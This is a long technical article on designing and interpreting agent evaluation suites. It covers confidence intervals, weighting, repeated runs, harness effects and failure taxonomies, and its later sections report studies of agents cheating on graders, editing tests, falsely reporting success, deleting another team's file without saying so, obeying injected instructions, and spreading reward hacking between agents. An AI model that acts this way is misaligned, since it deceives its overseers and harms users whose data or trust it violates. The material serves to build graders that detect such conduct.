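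By this estimate, `memory` and `tool_use` together make up 56% of the suite, while `summarization` makes up less than 4%. The total also includes the unit tests, although LangChain had advised leaving them out of comparisons between models the month before.

The post's correctness scores also don't match its task count, and it doesn't explain why. It defines correctness as tasks passed divided by total tasks and gives Claude 0.68, but 100 out of 138 is 0.72. The only total that fits all five correctness scores is 148. Perhaps ten tasks crashed and were counted as failures in one total but left out of the other. The ranking is the same either way, but comparing Claude's 0.68 with another model's share of 138 would introduce an error of about five points. A suite's developers should publish the number of passes, failures and crashes for each category, and state whether a crash counts as a failure.

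### How precise is each score?

Suppose the tasks in a category are a sample of all the similar tasks someone could have written. A 95% confidence interval then gives a range of plausible success rates on that larger set. The textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. For an agent that passes all five summarisation tasks, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, which is absurd. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same fault with an earlier LangChain benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, where some intervals shrank to nothing and others went above 100%. The formula is slightly overconfident even with 100 tasks. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

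They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Applied to the estimated counts, it gives:

| Model and category | Passed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, summarisation | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| GLM-5, summarisation | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, conversation | 1 of 21 | 1–23% |
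| GLM-5, conversation | 8 of 21 | 21–59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, memory | 26 of 39 | 51–79% |
| GPT-5.4, memory | 17 of 39 | 29–59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tool use | 33 of 38 | 73–94% |
| GPT-5.4, tool use | 29 of 38 | 61–87% |

When an agent passes all n tasks, the lower limit is n / (n + 3.84). Passing 10 out of 10 gives a lower limit of 72%, and an agent has to pass 35 out of 35 to reach 90%.

These intervals are too narrow if many tasks are variants of one another. Ten questions about the same customer database are weaker evidence than ten questions about different databases, because an agent that misreads the database may fail all ten. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters of related tasks makes intervals unreliable.

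In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small pass/fail evaluations. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which resample the results, for fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. By that rule, LangChain should publish only counts, such as "five of five", which are harder to misread than "1.0", for `summarization`, `retrieval`, `file_operations` and `unit_tests`.

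### Compare models on the same tasks

GLM-5's interval for `conversation` overlaps slightly with Claude's, but overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are equally good. Both models attempted the same 21 tasks, so an evaluator can compare them using only the tasks on which their results differed, as McNemar's test does. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either one.

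The published figures don't show which tasks each model passed. If GLM-5's eight successes included Claude's one, their results differed on seven tasks, all in GLM-5's favour. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1.6%. If Claude passed a task that GLM-5 failed, their results differed on nine tasks, eight of them in GLM-5's favour, and the probability is 3.9%.

Both probabilities are below the usual 5% threshold, but this pair has the largest gap of the ten pairs of models in the category. The simplest correction for this multiplies the probabilities by ten, giving 16% and 39%. A slightly less strict form of the test, which Arawjo recommends for small samples, gives 8% and 21% after the same correction. So Claude's low score is a good reason to investigate, but not proof that it is worse than GLM-5 at conversation.

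Detecting a small difference between agents takes many tasks. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 70% and 80%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That takes about 290 tasks per agent if the agents attempt different tasks. If they attempt the same tasks, and one succeeds where the other fails on a fifth of them, about 150 are enough. No category in the Deep Agents suite has close to 150 tasks.

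Some memory tests rely on a judging model, which adds another source of error. Arawjo found that running ordinary statistical tests on a judge's scores produces too many false positives. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was about 0.80 to 0.90, a level many researchers would consider excellent. For pass/fail verdicts, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. To correct the results, Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of human labels. The software requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items. With 39 memory tasks, a person could check all the judge's verdicts instead.

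### Choose the weights

The same category scores can produce different rankings depending on the weights. The next table uses three sets of weights. The last set is for an invented support assistant and gives 50% to `conversation`, 30% to `tool_use` and 20% to `memory`.

| Model | Every task equal (%) | Every category equal (%) | Support assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 42.0 |
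| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.6 | 75.6 | 48.1 |
| GLM-5 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 75.6 | 46.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 61.6 | 66.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5 passes three more tasks than GPT-5.4, but its plain average over the categories is lower, at 0.749 against 0.756, because it passed three of the five summarisation tasks and GPT-5.4 passed four. When every category has the same weight, one summarisation task counts almost as much as eight memory tasks. If GPT-5.4 had also passed only three summarisation tasks, its average would have been 0.727, below GLM-5's.

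Counting every task equally stops a handful of tasks from having so much influence, but each category's weight then changes whenever the team adds tests. In June 2026, CodSpeed (2026), a service that tracks software performance, listed changes to the Deep Agents repository that added tests for deleting files. If LangChain added five deletion tests that every model passed, GPT-5.4's total would rise from 65.9% to 67.1% even though the model hadn't changed.

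When the evaluation is used to choose a model, the weights should reflect how often each kind of task comes up and how serious a failure on it would be. The evaluator should set the weights before looking at the scores, then try a few other reasonable sets. If the top model changes, the category scores are a better basis for the decision than any single total.

### Run each task several times

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six model settings in two harnesses, ten times each, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores from the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and harness. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word.

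Scores vary more between runs when a category has few tasks. A typical standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points over 500 tasks. If the tasks in a smaller suite were equally unstable, the standard deviation would be about 5 points for 38 tasks and 15 points for five. A four-point rise in `tool_use` on one run after a prompt edit is therefore very weak evidence that the edit helped.

An agent's total score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses real business software, one run scored zero while another got through the first application before stalling.

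Repeated runs allow two further measures. For a task that an agent passes in c of m runs,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second the chance that all k do. If an agent passes a task in three of five runs, nine of the ten possible pairs of runs include a success and three consist of two successes. So pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3.

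One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works, while pass^5 is relevant to a company whose agent must handle the same request correctly every time.

Repeating runs doesn't make up for too few tasks. Ten runs of five summarisation tasks give a precise estimate for those five tasks, but putting n = 50 into the Wilson formula would give a falsely narrow interval because they are not 50 different tasks. An evaluator should also check whether one task explains the whole difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one setup led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. The experiment had no repeated runs, so the lead could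 easily have been luck.

### Very high and very low scores

A category is saturated when nearly every model scores near the maximum. In the April results, `file_operations` and `unit_tests` are saturated, and `retrieval` nearly is. Saturated categories raise every total by about the same amount and make the models look more alike. Saturation is also common in public benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* and judged 13 of the benchmarks largely saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%.

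Models may not have mastered an ability even if its category is saturated. Thirteen passes out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate of 77%, and the tests may also be easier than the tasks users bring. The older file tests, for example, didn't cover deletion.

A category score may be near zero because the tasks are hard or because they are broken. Shi and colleagues had people review some of the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. In one task, the grader required log messages to use particular wording that the instructions never mentioned. In the Gaia2 tasks that reached review, the software never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every agent ran out of time. Maintainers should check that a correct solution can pass each task before they treat a low category score as evidence of a weakness in the agent.

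### How much of the score comes from the harness?

NemoClaw, the best harness in the experiment by Li and colleagues, averaged 15.7 points more than a bare loop. But on one combination of services it scored 13%, while ZeroClaw, a weaker harness overall, scored 70%.

Shi and colleagues found that the model mattered much more than the harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The studies are compatible, because Shi and colleagues compared models ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 in only four harnesses, while Li and colleagues varied only the harness. A company choosing between two similar models may gain more by improving its harness, but one that uses a very small model will probably gain more by replacing the model.

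The next table gives some of Shi and colleagues' results on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks. Terminus-2 is a simple harness that works with any model through a text terminal. The other harness is the model developer's own, except for GLM 5.2, where it is Claude Code.

| Model | Other harness: passed (%) | Other harness: cost | Terminus-2: passed (%) | Terminus-2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
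| GPT-5.5 | 28.0 | $178 | 19.5 | $155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.7 | $269 | 15.9 | $293 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.4 | $74 | 11.0 | $89 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8.5 | $205 | 9.8 | $52 |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude by six tasks with the developers' own harnesses and by three with Terminus-2. Each task was run only once, so either lead could be due to chance.

The harness may also affect which tasks an agent solves. In an earlier set of results from Harbor, the project behind the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks in at least one of the two harnesses but only 11 in both. Some of this difference is probably chance, since an agent would not solve exactly the same tasks twice even in the same harness. To separate chance from the effect of the harness, an evaluator could run the agent twice in each harness and check whether the results differ more between harnesses than between runs in the same harness.

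A team can estimate how much the harness affects scores in the team's own categories by running two models in two harnesses. If both models' `summarization` scores rise by about the same amount in the second harness, the harness is the likely reason. If only one model's score rises, that model may suit the second harness better, and the team should report results for each combination of model and harness instead of ranking the models separately.

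### LangChain's redesign of July 2026

By July 2026, LangChain's agents were working on longer tasks, and the company moved most of its testing from small tests to complete jobs. Hollon and Chase describe three benchmarks:

| Kind of work | Benchmark | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous work | Harbor-Index, which includes software, search and data analysis | 82 |
| Conversation | A selection from τ³-Bench, with a simulated user | 30 |
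| Retrieval | ContextBench, with a collection of documents for each task | 30 |

Each task runs several times. The old capability tests remain as a fast lower layer, and each checks a specific behaviour, such as choosing a tool or using memory. A complete job can show that a change to the harness made the agent worse, and the small tests may show which part is responsible. LangChain was using the benchmarks to decide whether its next version could drop the to-do list and most of the system prompt. Small tests would be poor evidence for that decision, because an agent needs a to-do list mainly on long jobs.

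The new retrieval benchmark also replaces a category in which four of the five models had perfect scores. However, the redesign has no benchmark that tests memory or summarisation in a complete job, so a change that damages either could go unnoticed if the small tests miss it. In April the suite had only about five of these small tests for summarisation.

The new categories are still small. An agent that passes 15 of 30 retrieval tasks has a Wilson interval of 33% to 67%. Harbor-Index has more tasks, but they come from 29 public benchmarks, with fewer than three from each on average. It can provide a score for autonomous work in general but not for search or data analysis separately.

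The way the Harbor team chose the 82 tasks also affects how to read the scores:

1. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of attempts.
2. A judging model removed tasks that seemed broken or difficult for trivial reasons, leaving 307.
3. Human reviewers reduced these to 100.
4. The team repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that they couldn't repair or that became too easy, leaving 82.

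GPT-5.5's score of 28% therefore doesn't mean that it fails 72% of ordinary work. The selection may also put Gemini 3.1 Pro at a disadvantage, because it was one of the three models whose failures determined which tasks were kept. The other two were the predecessors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Time limits can also affect scores. The team usually set each limit at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's running time. The six lowest-scoring models ran out of time in 36.7% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the other three. A user who can leave an agent working overnight may get better results from a slow model than its score suggests.

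LangChain also keeps a "lite" selection that runs about eight times faster than the full set and costs about a sixth as much. It favours tasks that are hard but solvable. Shi and colleagues found that the strongest models' advantage over the others was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, which supports that choice. Scores on the lite selection can't be compared with scores on the full set, and the selection will become less useful as models start to pass most of it.

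### When to split, merge or retire a category

Maintainers should split a category when its parts rank agents differently or need different repairs. For example, Harbor compared native harnesses with Terminus-2. Among tasks that only one of the two harnesses solved, the native harnesses led 12 to 1 when the agent had to read an image, and Terminus-2 led 39 to 37 on the rest. Terminus-2 can't view images, so a separate image category would show maintainers what to repair.

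Each new category needs enough tasks to be worth scoring. Splitting LangChain's 39 `memory` tasks evenly between recall, implied preferences and saving would give three categories of 13, all below Arawjo's minimum of 15. The maintainers could tag the three kinds for now, report the counts, and make them separate categories once each has about 35 tasks.

Merging two categories makes sense if they rank agents the same way and developers fix their failures the same way. Shi and colleagues found that 12 of their 54 benchmarks were enough to approximate the rankings on all the others. Within most benchmarks, three well-chosen tasks came close to reproducing the full ranking. Tests of specialised skills, such as financial analysis and laboratory work, were harder to predict from the rest. A team that only needs to rank models could therefore drop many tests, but a team that maintains a harness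 should be more cautious because it also needs the scores for diagnosis. A category's small size alone is a poor reason to merge it. Combining `summarization` with `retrieval` would give 15 tasks, but developers could no longer tell from a low score whether to inspect the compaction code.

A category should stop counting towards comparisons when every model being compared passes nearly all its tests in repeated runs. The maintainers should first try to write harder tasks, because the ability may still matter to users. The old tests can stay in the fast layer, but the maintainers can delete them if users no longer need the ability.

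Whenever they make such a change, the maintainers should number the new version of the suite, record its task list and weights, and run at least one older agent on both versions. If that agent's total rises by six points on the new version, the tests have become easier for it, and the team shouldn't credit a newer agent's six-point gain to better performance.

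## Compare the categories with the ways agents fail

Maintainers can use scores to decide which categories to split, merge or retire, but they can't use scores to find failures that no task in the suite would trigger. To find those gaps, they have to read failed runs from outside the suite, work out why each one failed, and check whether the tasks in any category would have exposed the mistake.

### Find the decisive error in each run

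Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, analysed 170 failed runs from customer service, cloud operations, software development, web research and other settings. In each run they looked for the critical failure, which is the first error from which the agent did not recover. A suite's maintainers can adapt their method:

1. **Collect failed runs from real use.** The suite's own runs can fail only on what the suite already tests. Include some runs that seemed to succeed, because the agent may have cheated or misreported its work.
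2. **Mark every error.** Note the step, what happened in a few concrete words, and why it was wrong.
3. **Find the decisive error.** This is the earliest one from which the agent never recovered.
4. **Group the errors without looking at the suite's categories.** Someone who has the list in mind will tend to find memory errors because there is a `memory` category.
5. **Fix the definitions and try them on new runs.** If many errors don't fit, the groups need more work.
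6. **Build a table.** Put the groups of errors in rows and the suite's categories in columns, and look for rows that no category covers.

For example, an agent has to book a delivery for gate 14. It searches the wrong folder, then finds the right document but overlooks a note that the gate is closed on Fridays. It books a Friday and tells the manager that everything is arranged. The decisive error is overlooking the note, because the agent recovered from the bad search and made the false report only after booking the wrong day. A maintainer who recorded only the first or last error would blame retrieval or communication instead.

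Long runs contain many errors, and not all of them cause the run to fail. Barke and colleagues marked 295 errors in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents browse the web and handle files. An earlier dataset had labelled one step as the cause of failure in one of these runs, but the system recovered from that step by switching to another agent. The decisive error came later, when the system invented a file or path.

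To identify the decisive error, maintainers have to judge what would have happened without it. They can test that judgement by restarting the run just before the error, correcting the step and letting the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds in most attempts, they have probably found the decisive error.

The annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, and 62.5 hours in total. At that rate, 50 runs would take about 18 hours. An error type that causes 5% of failures has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so a sample of this size should reveal most of the common gaps.

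Software can help with larger samples. Barke and colleagues built a program that derives checks from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the earlier steps of the run. In one case it counted the T-shirt options in a tool's reply and compared the total with the number the agent had given the customer. A judging model then uses the failed checks to select the decisive step. This improved the accuracy of locating that step by 75% on average over earlier methods.

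### Compare the groups with published taxonomies

A failure taxonomy is a list of kinds of error, usually compiled by reading failed runs. Maintainers can use a published taxonomy to find clearer definitions and errors missing from their own sample. They should draft their own groups first, because a published list can bias them as much as the suite's categories can.

Barke and colleagues drew up nine categories. The run counts below were calculated from their published percentages, which account for 169 of the 170 runs. The last column gives each category's lowest and highest share among four groups of runs.

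| Decisive error | What happened | Runs | Share by group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | 52 | 21–34 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | It ignored directions or departed from the plan | 41 | 18–33 |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information that it needed from the user | 21 | 0–33 |
| Invention of new information | It made up, altered or dropped facts | 17 | 3–18 |
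| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the goal and planned for the wrong one | 13 | 0–15 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked it | 10 | 0–20 |
| System failure | A tool or service was unreachable | 8 | 0–14 |
| Intent not supported | No tool existed for the request | 6 | 0–7 |
| Invalid invocation | It made a malformed tool call | 1 | 0–2 |

Three people independently labelled 30 of the runs. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, which is very high agreement. Those runs came from the three settings used to develop the categories, so agreement could be lower elsewhere. The team then finalised the definitions and applied them to 45 runs from other datasets to check whether the categories also fit new settings.

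A malformed call was the decisive error in only one run, although three of ToolScan's seven error types concern arguments. The two results are compatible because an agent can often correct a malformed call after an error message, and because a wrong value that the tool accepts would fall under another heading in this list. A taxonomy of decisive errors is a better guide to why tasks fail than a taxonomy of all errors, which is useful for improving efficiency.

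MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, is more useful for systems where several agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems in how people specified the system, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. A harness that delegates to subagents can fail in all three ways even if each agent is competent alone.

Albayaydh and colleagues worked from papers rather than from runs. They listed more than sixty kinds of error named in their 27 sources and merged those that overlapped until six clusters remained:

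- wrong tools or arguments
- plans that violate constraints
- decline over long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe behaviour
- faults in the measurement itself

They report no agreement score for this grouping, but cite its similarity to several of the source taxonomies, including MAST and ToolScan. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built the clusters from those taxonomies. They also acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. The sixth cluster describes faulty tests, so it belongs in a review of the graders, not in a table of agent failures.

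The nine categories are the most practical starting point for a single agent because people have applied their definitions consistently. The six clusters are too broad to guide a repair, but they work well as a checklist for finding whole areas that a test suite has left out.

### Look for rows that no category covers

*OmniaBench* breaks down the errors that Claude Opus 4.7 made on the benchmark. The table compares this breakdown with the Deep Agents categories. Two of the shares were calculated by subtraction.

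| Kind of error | Share of errors (%) | Category named for it | Where it could still cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and decomposition | 36.7 | None | `tool_use` tasks with long chains of calls |
| Constraint violations | 16.5 | None | `memory` tasks, if the constraint is a stored preference |
| Other reasoning errors | 0.6 | None | Any difficult task |
| Poor reflection, giving up early and similar | 31.0 | None | `summarization` tasks that the agent has to resume |
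| Everything else, including malformed and redundant tool calls | 15.2 | `tool_use` for the tool errors | `tool_use` tasks |

The suite has no named category for about 85% of the errors, though it would still detect some of them. An agent that plans badly, for example, will fail some of the long `tool_use` tasks. But the developer will see a low `tool_use` score and may start by rewriting tool descriptions instead of improving the agent's planning.

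Maintainers can tell the two situations apart by counting, for each row, how many existing tasks an agent would fail if it made that error. A tag such as `long-plan` may be enough if there are plenty of these tasks, but the suite needs new ones if there are none. LangChain's newer end-to-end benchmarks probably contain many tasks that need planning, but they report results for whole jobs, so failures are also hard to diagnose.

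These percentages come from one model on one benchmark, and they are shares of errors, not of failed runs. A single run with five planning mistakes could therefore count for more than several runs that failed for other reasons. The multi-turn tasks in the hard subset of OmniaBench also have the longest reference chains of tool calls in their domains, so they probably produce more planning errors than ordinary work would.

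The figures justify writing some tests of planning, constraints and persistence, since a capable model clearly makes these errors. But they don't show that planning is the main weakness of agents in general, or that it should make up 37% of a test suite. A team should base the proportions of its suite on its own failed runs. If planning causes the same share of the team's failures as of the errors here, it should show up in about 18 of 50 failed runs.

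Barke and colleagues sort 169 decisive errors into nine categories. Misread tool output and departures from instructions or the plan account for 93 of the errors, but Deep Agents has no category named for either. Its `conversation` category does cover under-specified requests, the third-largest group. Blocked access and unreachable services are faults in the environment, but a suite can still test whether the agent reports them honestly or finds a permitted way around them.

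Some empty rows don't need a category. The maintainers should write tests for a rare error that deletes customer data before they write tests for a common one that wastes a few seconds. They should also look for empty columns. If a category has dozens of tasks but matches almost none of the failures in real use, they may want to remove it.

### Failures that build up over a long run

Small error rates compound over many steps, so short tests can miss differences that matter on long tasks. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). An agent with an error rate of 0.1% completes it 90% of the time.

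A small category of single-step tests would barely distinguish these two agents, because both could pass every test, even though the difference between them decides whether long tasks succeed. With 38 tests, the estimated size of LangChain's `tool_use` category, the first agent has a 68% chance of passing them all and the second has a 96% chance. An agent would have to pass about 380 tests out of 380 for the lower limit of its Wilson interval to reach 99%.

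The calculation leaves out recovery. If an agent makes an error in a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. A suite should therefore include tasks that already contain an error, such as a booking made for the wrong date in an earlier step, and check whether the agent notices and corrects it.

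Errors may also become more frequent as a run gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of web agents whose success rates reached 40–50% on short versions of tasks but could fall below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history, although the relevant information was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the original objective or got stuck in unproductive loops. In another 2025 study, software agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries that filled the context window further. Newer agents manage much longer tasks, so the success rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

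An evaluator can check whether an agent's error rate rises during a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. If an agent completes 80% of 50-step tasks and its error rate per step is constant, it should complete about 64% (0.8²) of similar 100-step tasks. A much lower result suggests that length itself is causing errors. This comparison works only if the longer tasks aren't harder in other ways, so a good design places the same task, such as booking a delivery, after 0, 50 and 200 steps of unrelated work.

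A script can detect many loops by counting identical calls that returned identical results. It should make an exception for waiting, because an agent that checks every minute whether a job has finished is not stuck. A test for loss of the goal can include one distinctive requirement in the request, such as an invoice in Swiss francs, and then give the agent a long stretch of detailed work that never mentions the requirement. The grader then checks the currency on the invoice.

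### Failures that spread between agents

An agent that behaves well in every test it takes alone can still behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models, and the agents could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

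When the record was empty and the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

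In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison alone would be weak evidence that a cheating neighbour causes an agent to cheat, because neighbours may influence each other in both directions. The controlled experiments, which changed what an agent saw before it began, are stronger evidence.

A maintainer whose harness uses subagents can borrow the design by running each task twice, once with a clean shared record and once with a bad example in it, such as a teammate's report that skipped a required check. The difference between the two results measures how easily the fault spreads. The maintainer should also test whether deleting the bad example helps more than marking it as rejected.

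### Failures that a completed task can hide

The sample of failed runs will miss cases in which the agent reached the expected result by unacceptable means, or persuaded the user that it had. Graders have to look for these directly:

| Failure | Example | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| False report of success | The agent reports a delivery as booked, although the form returned an error | Compares the final message with the booking system |
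| Gaming the grader | It edits the test that is supposed to check its program | Compares the test files with the originals |
| Exceeding permission | It deletes another team's files to free up space | Compares everything outside the task's scope before and after the run |
| Obeying injected instructions | A supplier's web page tells agents to email it the customer list, and the agent does | Checks whether the planted action took place |

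#### False reports

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks all cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An evaluator therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it followed the rules. Whether the agent answers truthfully is still worth testing separately, because a user will often have no other way to find out if it cheated.

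A false report can also be an honest mistake, since an agent may misread an error message and conclude that it made the booking. To tell honest mistakes from dishonest reports, the grader can check the trajectory for a clear sign of failure that the agent acknowledged before it reported success. Some of the HiL-Bench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 submitted work it had called impossible would meet that test.

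#### Gaming the grader

Cheating can account for a large part of an agent's score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating, so about 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files.

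Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the logs from the benchmark Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The three percentages have different denominators and come from different models and conditions, so they don't show how fast cheating has grown. Still, a low figure from an old audit is no reason to skip a new one.

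Instructions only partly prevented cheating. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under this prompt, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A grader that looked only for web searches would have overstated the prompt's effect.

Changing the environment may work better. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without reducing success on the tasks. But hardened tasks can't show whether an agent would cheat if it could. A suite therefore needs hardened tasks for cleaner capability scores and tasks with a deliberate loophole to measure the tendency to cheat.

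*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes the second approach. It adds loopholes to command-line and coding tasks, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni argues that human inspection and judging models can both be unreliable. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a judging model very effective in unambiguous cases of cheating on programming problems, and found that hidden extra tests added little. The two papers could both be right if judges recognise blatant cheating, such as an edited test file, but struggle with shortcuts that could pass for legitimate work. Planting a loophole settles in advance whether using it counts as cheating, but it can't reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to plant.

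#### Exceeding permission

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, published on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' complaints about agents from public posts. A language model sorted 3,607 reports into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 6.0% as reward hacking. About 3% described severe harm.

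Nobody verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because the number of runs without problems is unknown. People are also more likely to notice a deleted folder than a manipulated test. Still, the reports are a useful check on taxonomies drawn from benchmarks, since a team that tests only for cheating would miss the kind of problem users report most often.

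Tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions need to include something worth protecting outside the task. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. Evaluators should therefore use copies of outside services where they can, and check the network logs as well as the files the agent was supposed to change.

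### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists results for 20 models, and the table adds figures from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网), and from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

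| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The developer is also a poor predictor of a model's result, because two of Google's models differ by more than 50 points.

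An average over 25 scenarios can hide different patterns. A rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. A company could avoid the first problem by keeping the agent away from one kind of task, but the second would require monitoring it on every task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can check which pattern a model shows.

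The rate also combines several rows of the table of hidden failures. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A maintainer would respond by tightening file permissions, which would not stop an agent from editing its own tests.

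Gray Swan measures obedience to injected instructions separately, and the models rank differently than they do on cheating. With 15 different attacks, attackers hijacked Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, the lowest rates, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On cheating, all the Gemini 4 models ranked behind the seven best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who used cheating rates to choose an agent for reading untrusted email could easily pick the wrong one.

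### Make safety and reliability categories, or measure them on every task?

*OmniaBench* treats "reliability and safety" as one of ten capabilities, although the two need different treatment. The Deep Agents suite has no category for either.

Evaluators can measure reliability without separate tasks by repeating the suite's existing ones and reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. OmniaBench ran two models up to eight times and found that pass^k fell quickly as k rose. A separate set of reliability tasks would measure consistency only on those tasks, and an agent that is consistent on them may still be inconsistent on others.

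Safety is harder to reduce to one score. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues audited four benchmarks of agent safety in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a stored run is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys injected instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful requests.

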